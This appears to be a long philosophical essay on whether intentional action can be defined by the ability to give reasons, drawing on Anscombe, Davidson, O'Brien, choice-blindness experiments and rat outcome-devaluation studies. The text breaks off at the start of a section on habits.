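# Can intentional action be defined, if animals act intentionally without giving reasons?

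## What is intentional action, and what would count as defining it?

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, as opposed to by accident, by reflex or unknowingly. A woman who crosses a road to get to the bakery crosses it intentionally. If she trips on the kerb, she trips by accident, even though she is crossing the road on purpose. She is also digesting her breakfast, which she would do whether or not she knew it. Halfway over she sneezes, and she knows she is sneezing but can't help it.

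Philosophers of action want to know what the crossing has that the tripping, the digesting and the sneezing lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives examples of acting that range from a fire burning a log, through ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird, to a person making a phone call or knitting a sweater. The fire acts only in a thin sense, while the ants and the cat act in a richer one. A tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle sets human intentional action apart from the rest, as the work of reason. The cat is a difficult case because it seems to stalk the bird on purpose but can't tell anyone why.

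Something a person does not do intentionally may still be their action, or it may not be their action at all. The American philosopher Donald Davidson showed the difference in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) with the example of a man spilling coffee. If the man tips out his cup meaning to spill the coffee, he spills it intentionally. If he tips out the cup thinking it holds tea, spilling the coffee is still his action, but he does not do it intentionally. If someone jogs his elbow, the spilling is not his action. Mistakes are like the second case, actions that are not done intentionally. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose (one can only pretend to), but a misreading is still a reading, and the person set out to read the sign.

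### Three uses of "intention"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opened *Intention* (1957), which set the terms for much of the later debate, by separating three uses of the word. The first is intention for the future, as when the woman at the kerb intends to visit her sister on Thursday. The second is the intention with which someone acts, as when she crosses the road with the intention of buying bread. The third is intentional action, such as her crossing the road.

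Anscombe thought it implausible that the word has three meanings, as "bank" has two. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) concludes that an account of any one of the three ought to explain why it is so closely tied to the others. The ties are not obvious, because one can occur without another. The woman can intend to visit her sister without having done anything about it yet. Someone may drum his fingers on a table intentionally and yet, if asked, have no further purpose to report.

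Davidson changed his mind about which of the three explains the others. In 1963 he took acting with an intention to be basic and assumed that plain intending would be easy to understand once the rest was in place. When he worked on intending in the 1970s, he found it the hardest of the three and came to think that the other two depend on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers are still deeply divided over whether to treat intention as a state of mind that explains intentional action.

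Anscombe's own list begins with the *expression* of intention for the future, where most later writers put the state of intending. *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* (2017) discusses this difference. An expression of intention is an utterance or conventional sign used to state what one is doing or going to do, such as "I'm going for a walk". The difference matters for animals because a cat may be able to intend things, but it doesn't express intentions in this sense.

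### Under a description

Davidson's most famous example is a man at home who flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to the fact that he is in. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but he had no reason for alerting the prowler.

Davidson concludes that a reason explains what someone did under some descriptions and not under others. The man flipped the switch because he wanted the light on, and flipping the switch was the same event as alerting the burglar. If a reason applied to an event however it was described, his reason for alerting the burglar would also be that he wanted the light on, which is absurd.

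"Intentionally" works the same way. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though the man is Polonius and there is only one killing. If "intentional" were a label for a class of events, this killing would have to be both inside and outside the class, so Davidson denies that there is any such class. A definition must therefore cover a three-place relation between a person, what they do, and the description under which they do it intentionally, rather than classify each event as simply intentional or not.

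On Davidson's view, an event is a person's action if what he does is intentional under at least one description. Alerting the burglar is therefore the man's action, although he did not do it intentionally. The view also gives the right result in the tea example. But it explains action in terms of doing something intentionally, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to explain doing something intentionally in terms of action.

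Anscombe had made the point about descriptions earlier, with the example of a man sawing a plank. In the extract printed in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, he may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. In a 1965 paper, reprinted in her *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981), she adds that the descriptions under which people intend things can be vague. Someone who means to put a book down on a table puts it in one particular spot, but he does not mean to put it in that spot or in any other.

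Hornsby prefers to say that the person who flips the switch and turns on the light has done two different things, where Davidson would say that one action has two descriptions. Either way, we get the same answer about what the person did on purpose.

The cat seems to need the same treatment. While it stalks the bird, it is also flattening some seedlings, and most people would say that only the stalking is on purpose. But people are choosing between those descriptions, and the cat cannot offer one of its own.

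### What a definition would have to do

The most demanding kind of definition is a reductive analysis. It states conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something, without relying on the idea it is meant to explain. For intentional action, it would complete the sentence "someone does A intentionally if and only if …".

One simple definition is that someone does A intentionally if and only if she knows that she is doing A. This deals correctly with digestion, the burglar and Smith's plank, but such knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for intentional action.

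It is too narrow because it leaves out things people do intentionally. Davidson imagines a man trying to make ten carbon copies at once as he writes. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, only that he is trying. If all ten copies come out, he has made them intentionally.

This condition is also too wide, since the woman who sneezes knows that she is sneezing but does not sneeze intentionally. A stronger example comes from Speaks, who uses it against a stricter condition. A person who falls over from dizziness may know, just by feeling it, both that she is falling and that dizziness is the cause, but she is not falling intentionally.

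Adding that the movement must not be involuntary rules out the sneeze and the fall, but it makes the definition circular. Anscombe objected that using the notion of the involuntary at this stage assumes we have already solved the kind of problem under discussion. She saw the same danger in her own approach, since "reason for acting" and "acting", in the relevant sense, may each need the other to explain it.

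One can also weaken the candidate definition to avoid counterexamples. Speaks borrows such a version from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, on which, whenever someone acts intentionally, there is *something* she does in the belief that she is doing it. The man with the carbon copies meets this condition because he believes that he is writing, and the man who alerts the burglar meets it because he believes that he is flipping a switch. The weaker principle may well be true, but it cannot pick out the descriptions under which someone acts intentionally, as a definition must.

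What counts as circular depends on how ambitious the definition is. A modest definition can assume that a person is raising her arm and only has to explain what makes her raising it intentional. An ambitious one has to build the action itself out of events such as her arm's going up, without assuming that she is doing anything. Ludwig Wittgenstein, Anscombe's teacher, is usually read as raising the ambitious question when he asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it.

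A definition of intentional action may be about the concept, which is what people grasp when they understand the word "intentionally", or about the thing itself, in which case it says what acting intentionally consists in. For example, anyone who can ask for a glass of water has the concept of water, but chemists had to discover that water consists of H₂O.

Teaching someone the concept of intentional action and saying what intentional action consists in have different standards. Suppose someone proposes that to wave intentionally is to wave because one intends to wave intentionally. This couldn't teach the concept to a person who lacks it, but it may be acceptable as an account of what waving intentionally consists in, because the word "intentionally" is repeated only in the description of what the person intends. The *Intention* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it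 as an open question whether such an account can be circular in this way.

The second project could produce a formula that holds in every possible case and still gets the order of explanation backwards. Suppose that people always know, without observing themselves, what they are intentionally doing. This knowledge may still not be what makes their actions intentional. Speaks thinks the explanation runs the other way: his walking to the refrigerator intentionally is why he knows, without observing himself, that he is walking there. Similarly, a test that relies on asking people for their reasons might sort human actions perfectly without settling what the intentional ones have in common, or whether a cat's stalking has it too.

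### Three claims that cannot all be true

The trouble with the cat can now be put exactly.

1. Acting intentionally requires being able to give reasons for what one does.
2. Some non-human animals act intentionally.
3. Those animals cannot give reasons.

The first and third claims together imply that the animals in question do not act intentionally, which contradicts the second. Any two of the three claims are consistent. The conflict does not depend on having a complete definition, because the first claim states only a necessary condition. A philosopher who thinks intentional action involves much more than reason-giving still has to resolve the conflict in the cat's case.

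Each claim has some support. The first draws on Anscombe's proposal that intentional actions are the ones to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this a key early claim in a strikingly social approach to the subject. The claim that the agent must be *able* to answer goes further, but many readers have found it a natural step.

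Ordinary speech supports the second claim. People say that the cat is creeping towards the tree to catch the bird, or that the squirrel is digging because it thinks there are nuts there, and they think they are speaking literally. The third claim seems close to a truism if giving a reason means stating one, since cats and squirrels don't state anything.

Anscombe herself was drawn to all three. In a passage quoted in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020), she allows that brutes can have intentions, "though lacking any distinct expression of intention". Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, finds a puzzle here. On Anscombe's account, people act intentionally under descriptions they could give themselves. Since animals cannot describe anything, it seems to follow that they cannot act intentionally, but Anscombe denies that this follows.

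One could reject the first claim. Perhaps an agent must *have* reasons but need not be able to state them. Or perhaps something other than reasons makes an action intentional, such as having the right mental causes, as the causal theory holds. One could instead reject the claim about animals and hold that a stalking cat, however clever, does not act intentionally. Aristotle came close to this view, since he granted animals voluntary movement but reserved action proper for mature human beings. More recently, Matthew Boyle, whom Marcus quotes, writes of human beings that "we are the only creatures that act intentionally". To reject the third claim, one would have to find something in animal behaviour that counts as giving a reason, presumably without words.

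The remaining option is to keep all three sentences and deny that they conflict, on the grounds that "intentionally" has more than one sense. The woman crossing the road would then act intentionally in a sense that requires reason-giving, and the cat in a sense that does not. Anyone who takes this option has to explain how the senses are related, since few people think English uses one word for both merely by accident, as it does with "bank". Marcus looks for a middle position, on which the word's sense is "if not univocal, then at least continuous" between the human and animal cases.

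## Is an action intentional when the agent would give a reason for it if asked?

Anscombe held that we can ask "Why?" about anything a person does on purpose, and that this distinguishes intentional actions from everything else people do and from what happens to them. She meant the "Why?" that asks for a person's reason for acting. Speaks distinguishes this use from two others. Someone who hears that a man walked out of a lecture may ask "Why?" and learn his reason, that he needed more coffee. Someone who hears that the lights went out may ask "Why?" and learn the cause, a blown fuse. Someone who hears that the cafeteria is serving french fries may ask "Why?", meaning "How do you know?", and learn that the sign said so.

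### Replies that reject the question

Anscombe explains what it means for this question to apply to an action mostly by describing replies that reject it. Singh sorts these replies into three kinds in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*.

The simplest way to reject the question "Why are you doing that?" is to say "I was not aware I was doing that." Singh imagines someone spraying his lawn with grass killer that he thinks is weed killer. A neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer on it, and he replies, "This is grass killer!?" If the neighbour had asked only why he was spraying the lawn, he would have accepted the question and said that he wanted to kill the weeds.

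If an agent says he didn't know he was doing something, his reply doesn't prove it. In the extract from *Intention* in God and the Good Life, Anscombe points out that the reply may be a lie. Sometimes it hardly makes sense. If a man with a saw in his hand says he didn't know he was sawing a plank, we have to work out what he might mean, and perhaps he just doesn't know the word "plank".

A person can also reply that the movement was involuntary. Anscombe can't use that notion without assuming what she wants to explain, so she picks out a narrower class of movements. We can describe these movements in purely physical terms and know of them without observing them, but we don't know their causes without observation. Her example is the jerk that sometimes goes through the whole body as a person falls asleep.

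Finally, someone may reply with evidence or with a cause. Anscombe imagines asking a man why he knocked a cup off the table. He says he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. His answer gives a cause but not a reason. A reason can also mention something earlier, as "He killed my father" does when it is given as a reason for killing someone. Anscombe thinks revenge differs from the cup case because it involves ideas of good and harm. The avenger thinks of the earlier deed as bad and of his own as doing harm in return, whereas the man who jumped had no such thought about the cup. She admits that the distinction isn't always clear, since "I put it down because he told me to" might give a reason or a cause.

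The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* lists several kinds of reply that accept the question: answers that mention something future ("To end the war"), answers that interpret the action ("Out of curiosity"), answers that mention something past as a ground for doing good or harm ("They attacked us first"), and "No reason".

For Anscombe, someone who answers "No reason" when asked why they acted still accepts the question. She compares this to asking how much money I have in my pocket, which is a proper question even if the answer is "None". Singh infers that, for Anscombe, everyone who acts for a reason acts intentionally, but some people act intentionally for no reason. Singh also notes that some remarks by the philosopher Michael Thompson suggest a different reading of Anscombe, on which people who act intentionally always act for a reason.

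### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house from a source that someone has poisoned. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war, and the poisoner has told the man that good men will take power if the chiefs die. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, its muscles contract, its shadow on a rockery looks like a face, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe asks what the man is doing.

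Anscombe keeps asking a man at a pump "Why?". He is moving his arm up and down because he is operating the pump, operating the pump because he is replenishing the water supply, and replenishing the water supply because he is poisoning the people in the house. If we ask why he is clicking out that rhythm, he will probably say that he hadn't noticed, so we exclude that description. The remaining descriptions form a series. As Anscombe summarizes it, each description gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and the last gives the intention with which he does all the rest.

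Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the descriptions to nested Russian dolls. To say why the man is moving his arm is to say what larger thing he is doing in moving it, so within an action "why" and "what" are the same question. Thompson (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, adds that the man's own reasoning would go in the opposite order, from the aim of poisoning the household to moving his arm.

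The agent must be able to see each step as a way of bringing about the next. Someone can't be going upstairs to get a camera if he knows the camera is in the basement. This requirement also limits which results count as part of the action. As Millgram reads the example, the man at the pump hopes that a change of regime will lead to a utopia but has no idea how it would, so he is changing the regime but not bringing about utopia.

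Suppose the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. If this is true, Anscombe thinks, he has not accepted the question about the poisoning. But even Anscombe doubts that people can settle what they intend simply by announcing it. If they could, a murderer could clear himself by deciding that he had intended only to earn his wages.

### Practical knowledge

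A man who says "I was not aware I was doing that" is saying he lacked practical knowledge, the knowledge agents have of what they are intentionally doing. Anscombe says this knowledge does not rest on observation. People usually know whether their knees are bent without relying on a tingle in the knee. Similarly, a teacher writing on a blackboard knows what she is writing without reading it, while her students have to look.

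Anscombe's example of a shopping list shows another difference. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list but he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be silly to correct it by changing the list. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list because when it doesn't match what happens, the agent has made a mistake in acting.

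The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Anscombe also describes her example of a man who directs a building project from a distance. He gives orders for every step but sees none of the work and gets no reports. If all goes well, he knows what the workers are doing. Anscombe herself asks how this can be knowledge if the workers may not carry out his orders.

The man at the pump knows mainly how the things he is doing fit together. He can say that he is moving his arm *because* he is pumping water. Anscombe, borrowing from Thomas Aquinas, calls practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action takes this to mean at least that the man's understanding of what he is doing helps make it the action it is. Without that understanding, his arm would still move and water would still flow, but he would not be intentionally poisoning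 anyone.

Davidson's man with the carbon copies seemed to make ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. Some philosophers reply that this depends on whether he can try again. If he can check the copies and make more, he can know that he is making ten even though he has only managed five so far, just as someone can be crossing a road before reaching the other side. If he has only one try, they say, making ten good copies would be too much of a fluke to be intentional.

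This reply doesn't help with an example from John Schwenkler, who has written a guide to *Intention*. A man is filling a cistern with poisoned water. He knows that several cisterns in the area are broken, but not which ones, and his happens to be sound. He is in full control of what he is doing and can say why he is doing it, but he can say only that he *thinks* he is filling the cistern. If Schwenkler is right, the question "Why?" can apply even when the agent lacks practical knowledge.

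### The definition written out

The reason-giving definition turns Anscombe's question into a test.

> A person does A intentionally if and only if she would give a reason for doing A if asked "Why are you doing A?"

"A" stands for a description of what the agent does, so the man at the pump can pass the test for "poisoning the household" and fail it for "casting a shadow". The definition implies two claims. The necessity claim is that everyone who does something intentionally would give a reason for it if asked. The sufficiency claim is that everyone who would give a reason for what they are doing is doing it intentionally.

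This definition is close to Anscombe's proposal, but hers depends on whether the question "Why?" applies to an action, not on what the agent would say if asked. The definition also requires the agent to give a reason, whereas for Anscombe the question still applies if the agent answers that they had none.

An action can be intentional even if the agent would not give a reason for it when asked. A man who is drumming his fingers on the table on purpose may truthfully answer "No reason" when we ask him why. The natural response is to go back to Anscombe's wording and say only that the question "Why?" must *apply*.

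### O'Brien on acting for no reason

O'Brien argues that the question doesn't apply to idle actions either. She starts with a different exchange, in which someone asks, "Why did you steal the tarts?", and the other person replies, "I didn't steal the tarts!" The reply corrects the question's mistaken presupposition that the person stole them. O'Brien calls a question sound if at least one answer of the kind requested is true. No answer of the form "I stole them because …" is true here, so the question is unsound, and she thinks an unsound question does not apply.

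Suppose a woman is idly raising her hand and someone asks her why. The question calls for answers such as "to stretch my muscles" or "to catch my friend's attention", but none of these is true. When she says "No reason", O'Brien argues, she is correcting the assumption that she had one. So there are intentional actions to which the question "Why?" doesn't apply.

O'Brien thinks the comparison with money in a pocket fails. "None" directly answers "How much?" because zero is a quantity, but "No reason" doesn't name a reason.

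O'Brien's argument depends on "Why?" presupposing that there is a reason, and one might doubt that it does. "Who is at the door?" leads us to expect that somebody is there, but "Nobody" seems a good answer. O'Brien appeals to the point of asking "Why?", which is to find out what the agent saw as attractive or required in the action. The asker doesn't learn this from "No reason", but she could be disappointed without having presupposed anything false. Anscombe's claim may therefore withstand this argument, but the reason-giving definition still fails, because a person who says "No reason" hasn't given a reason, whether or not the question was a good one.

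O'Brien also considers two ways of weakening Anscombe's claim. The first is to say that the question applies whenever it draws out the agent's practical knowledge. The woman with her hand up knows that she is just raising it, with no further aim, and "No reason" expresses this knowledge, whereas "I didn't realize I was doing that" expresses no practical knowledge. This sorts the examples correctly, but O'Brien objects that practical knowledge alone now does the sorting and the request for reasons has become "a theoretical third wheel". The second is to stipulate that the question only ever seeks practical knowledge. This wouldn't help, because it would no longer be the question people ordinarily ask, and Anscombe's idea was attractive because it started from an everyday practice.

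The other way is to limit the claim to paradigmatic intentional actions. O'Brien considers Schwenkler's comparison between asking the reason for an intentional action and asking who won a competitive game, both of which are sensible questions. If a game without a score is a defective game, perhaps an idle action is a defective intentional action. O'Brien replies that we would then have to explain what "paradigmatic" means, and that idle actions have a great deal in common with other intentional actions. The woman knows what she is doing and how to do it, and she controls her arm so that it moves as she means it to.

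O'Brien has another explanation for why idle actions might seem defective. Most adults have elaborate plans and are sensitive to what others expect of them, so they rarely bother to act without a reason. Raising a hand for no reason is out of character for such an agent, but that doesn't make it a lesser case of intentional action. O'Brien seems right, since otherwise we would need one standard for people who are usually idle and another for busy people.

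### Actions done from emotion

"Arational Actions" (1991), by the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, describes intentional actions that are harder to dismiss as fringe cases than idle actions, because they matter more to the people who do them. Someone jumps for joy, ruffles the hair of a person she loves, or hurls a faulty tin opener across the room. In another example, a woman tears at a photograph of someone she hates and gouges out the eyes. She doesn't believe this will hurt her enemy, and she isn't trying to achieve anything by it. According to Hursthouse, she acts intentionally but not for a reason, because she acts in the grip of an emotion.

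Singh quotes Hursthouse praising Anscombe's *Intention* as an account that needs no radical improvement. Anscombe can deal with these cases, since "Because I hate her" is much like "Out of curiosity". An agent who gives that second answer is interpreting the action, and so accepts the question "Why?"

It is less clear that "Because I hate her" gives a reason. It makes the gouging intelligible, but it doesn't mention anything the woman thought good about it. A defender could use "reason" loosely enough to include this answer. But "It made me jump" also makes behaviour intelligible by mentioning something the person felt, and it isn't supposed to count as a reason. The defender would have to explain why hatred gives a reason and fright doesn't, without relying on the claim that the woman who gouged the photograph acted on purpose and the man who knocked over the cup didn't. Anscombe's contrast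 in terms of good and harm doesn't obviously explain the difference, since the woman knows she is harming nobody.

### When asking changes what happens

Some agents have reasons they would not give if asked. A spy photographing a bridge may walk away if someone asks her why. A girl playing hide-and-seek is keeping quiet on purpose, but if her brother asks her why, she will either give no reason or stop keeping quiet by answering.

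The problem is the "if asked" in the definition, which uses what the agent would say under questioning to decide what she is doing when nobody is questioning her. Robert Shope named this sort of mistake "the conditional fallacy" in 1978. It can also make unintentional behavior look intentional. Suppose a woman is humming without noticing. If a colleague asks why she is humming, she learns from the question that she is, and she may well say, "It keeps me calm." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection to using the question to prove that agents always know what they are doing, since they may have learned it from being asked.

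Asking afterwards would help with the girl, who will explain her reasons once the game is over. But people forget their reasons and may then reconstruct them.

### Reasons people did not act on

A cook's hand jerks back from a hot pan before she feels any pain. Asked why she pulled it away, she says, "So that I wouldn't get burnt." She is sincere, and that would have been a good reason, but the movement was a reflex. By the definition, it was intentional. The sufficiency claim is therefore false if people ever sincerely give reasons for things they didn't do on purpose, and psychologists have found that people give reasons very readily.

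Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported several experiments on whether people can say what influenced them. In one, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no. A similar survey of 378 people, using four different nightgowns, also found an effect of position.

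In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Over eight such prompts, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide."

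The detergent experiment is the closest match to the cook example. The students named a detergent on purpose, but "Tide" seems to have simply come to mind, and they then gave reasons for thinking of it.

People also mistook an effect for a cause. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked his appearance, mannerisms and accent more, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that these features had made them dislike him, when his coldness had made them dislike the features.

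Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They added that their own predictions about these influences were no better than the participants' reports. They thought people rely on general ideas about what influences what, which work well when the real influence is obvious and plausible.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people have misread the stocking experiment because they confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A parallel point applies to reasons. Suppose a shopper chose the pair on the right because it seemed softest to her, and it seemed softest because of where it lay. Its position influenced her, but her operative reason, the consideration she acted on, was that the stockings were soft. She may have been right about that reason even though she was wrong that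 the pair was the softest. So the experiment doesn't show that the shoppers gave reasons they hadn't acted on, though it leaves little ground for confidence that the reasons they gave were the ones they acted on.

Choice-blindness experiments avoid this difficulty by asking people to explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported only afterwards.

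Raters who didn't know which explanations were for switched faces found them no different in emotion, detail or confidence from the explanations people gave for their real choices. Some explanations for the switched faces mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so these features can't have been the reasons for the original choice. Others fitted only the face the person had chosen. One man praised a woman's smile, though the woman in the photograph he was now holding wasn't smiling.

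Detection rates vary a lot with the task. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% of switches between sad ones. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports a 61% detection rate for decisions about identifying a person, but people detected only 19% of the switches on the spot.

People may also notice a switch and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people in two computer experiments, each with eight switches in 30 trials. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and asked afterwards which switches they had noticed. Participants had noticed switches without reporting them at the time, and their pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they said anything. Grassi and colleagues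 conclude that people are much less blind to their choices than earlier studies suggested. The result may not fully apply to the card experiment, because their participants looked at each picture for five seconds before speaking and no conjuring trick was used. There is also little data on the most important cases, since only 11 people in the first experiment had any switches that they reported neither at the time nor later.

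If Grassi and colleagues are right, many of the explanations in these experiments came from people who were playing along, perhaps out of politeness, rather than sincerely mistaken. This would defend self-knowledge against the experiments, but it would not defend the definition, which requires only that the agent *would give* a reason. Polite participants give reasons as fluently as mistaken ones.

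Choice blindness shows how little a stated reason proves. Someone who relied on asking would conclude that the participants had intentionally chosen the faces they rejected. But it isn't strictly a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because the definition covers only things people do, and the participants never chose the faces they ended up with.

One repair is to require that the agent would give her *operative* reason, the one she acted on. This excludes the cook, who had none. But a shopper who took the stockings for one reason and sincerely reports another would also fail the test, even though she plainly chose them on purpose. So would people who deceive themselves about their motives. The repair makes the sufficiency claim easier to defend but the necessity claim harder. One could avoid this by requiring only that the agent *have* an operative reason, whether or not she would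 report it, but then the definition no longer depends on what she would say if asked.

### Being able to answer

Another revision says that an action is intentional when the agent is able to give a reason for it if asked, rather than when the agent would give one. The actions of the spy and the girl behind the curtain then count as intentional, because both could explain themselves if they chose to.

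The result depends on which ability we mean. A woman who sneezes has the general ability to give reasons, so if that is enough, her sneeze is intentional. Requiring the ability to give a reason for *this* action rules out the sneeze, but the idle finger-drummer fails again, since he has no reason to give. The cook still passes, because she can produce a reason for what her hand did.

Requiring that an agent be able to state a reason also excludes people who have reasons but have lost the means to state them. After a stroke, a man may be unable to speak, write or understand questions, and still go to the kitchen on purpose to get a glass of water. If we say that he could give a reason if he had language, we are attributing a reason to him based on how he behaves, and we could do the same for some animals.

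O'Brien, by contrast, thinks we can usually ask people for reasons because they have exercised rational abilities, such as weighing pros and cons or fitting an action into a plan. This explains why we also ask for reasons for beliefs, preferences and failed attempts, none of which are successful intentional actions. It also explains why the reason-giving definition seems right for so much of what adults do. But it doesn't give us a new definition of intentional action, because people exercise the same abilities in forming a belief.

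### Does "reason for acting" already mean "reason for acting intentionally"?

Even a version with no counterexamples would still use the phrase "reason for acting". If anything that explains what someone did counted as a reason in this sense, the face at the window would be a reason for knocking over the cup. To exclude the face, we need the special sense of "acting" that leaves out jumping with fright, and this is the circle Anscombe feared. She thought that asking which sense of "Why?" she meant was the same as asking what "reason for acting" means.

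Speaks reconstructs a way to avoid the circularity, using knowledge without observation in place of reasons. On this version, someone acts intentionally if she knows without observation both what she is doing and what is causing her to do it. The first condition excludes a patient who watches in a mirror while a machine moves her arm. But the second condition fails because self-deceived people, who are wrong about why they are acting, still act intentionally. Speaks sees no way to solve this problem.

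Anscombe's other way to avoid circularity is to list the answers that grant that the question "Why?" applies, such as those about a future aim or a past injury. She then identifies the question as the one that has answers in this range. The list doesn't use the phrase "reason for acting", but it includes "No reason", which one can also say about a hiccup. Anscombe accepts that "For no particular reason" doesn't always make sense as an answer, but to know when it does, we seem to need some prior idea of which things people do on purpose.

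She also argues that it couldn't be the only answer. If people never had anything else to say, her question "Why?" wouldn't exist, and neither would intentional action. As Millgram puts it, an action can stand on its own now and then, but not most of the time. So idle actions count as intentional partly because they belong to lives full of actions done for reasons. O'Brien replies that this may explain how we come to have the concept of intentional action, but that it doesn't follow that any particular intentional action is done for a reason.

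Anscombe was certainly trying to say which actions are intentional. Her section summaries describe intentional actions as "defined" by the question "Why?", and later refer to the range of answers "which range we use to define the class". But she can't have thought she had a reductive analysis, given her own worry about circularity. She also didn't propose the counterfactual definition, which leaves out the idle actions she was careful to include.

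Her interpreters disagree about how much more to read into the proposal. O'Brien reports that Schwenkler takes it as an "if and only if" claim, while Roger Teichmann, who stresses Anscombe's interest in how people use language, may not think she was stating conditions at all. Anscombe denied that when we call an action intentional, we mention an extra feature it has at the time. Late in the book she says that "intentional" relates to a form of description of events, and in the same section she discusses intention in animals, which can't answer the question "Why?"

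## What do experiments show about animals acting for goals?

A cat can't answer the question "Why?", but an experimenter can change its circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes. If the cat is stalking a bird to catch it, the stalking should depend on whether the cat wants the bird and on whether stalking is a way of getting it. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the early 1980s, mostly on rats pressing levers.

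In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed explaining an animal's action as intentional only when there is experimental evidence that it came from a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action would bring it about. To look for the desire, researchers change how much the outcome is worth to the animal (the value test). To look for the belief, they change whether the behaviour produces the outcome (the link test). Behaviour that adjusts to both changes is goal-directed action.

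In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) point out that people are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what it wants. Evolution has fitted animals to their normal surroundings, so even behaviour with no belief or desire behind it will look sensible there. They argue that researchers can tell whether beliefs and desires are behind an animal's behaviour only by putting it in a situation where the usual rules don't hold.

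### Making the food aversive

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the first experiment of the type psychologists call outcome devaluation. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whatever they did. The experimenters then used injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, to give one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer delivered anything. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

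The lever delivered nothing in the final test, which matters because food would have let the rats learn during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without it, they had to rely on having learned separately that pressing produced this food and that this food was bad.

The result is a problem for the oldest associative explanation of lever pressing, on which food just strengthens a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it. That strengthening would happen during training, so making the food aversive later, away from the lever, shouldn't affect the connection, and both groups should have pressed equally.

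Another associative explanation is harder to exclude. Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a sound that signalled food, and perhaps the rats similarly linked the box with food and found it less exciting once the food was bad. The control group partly rules this out. In the second of Adams and Dickinson's two experiments, the earned food and the free food alternated strictly within each session, so the rats should have linked the box with both. But they may have linked the lever itself more closely with the earned food, since they were usually touching it just before that food arrived.

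*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports signs of such a Pavlovian influence. The researchers trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sugar solution in a single session. They used lithium chloride to make half the rats ill immediately afterwards and the other half ill six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats were made ill immediately after the sugar session, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. The extra taste reduced the first action but had no effect on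 the second.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that a Pavlovian process influences actions close to the reward, while earlier actions depend on how good or bad the animal has found the reward to be. If they are right, a change in the last movement before eating is weak evidence of a goal, and a change several steps earlier is better evidence. It would therefore be better to test a cat's slow approach than its pounce.

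The need for a second taste also shows how easily a researcher could overlook goal-directed action. In an example from Heyes and Dickinson, making rats thirsty instead of hungry ought to change how much they want sugar solution. Their pressing does change, but only if they have previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would conclude that the pressing wasn't goal-directed. Heyes and Dickinson therefore accept that no single failed test is decisive, since the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing.

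### The same movement as a habit

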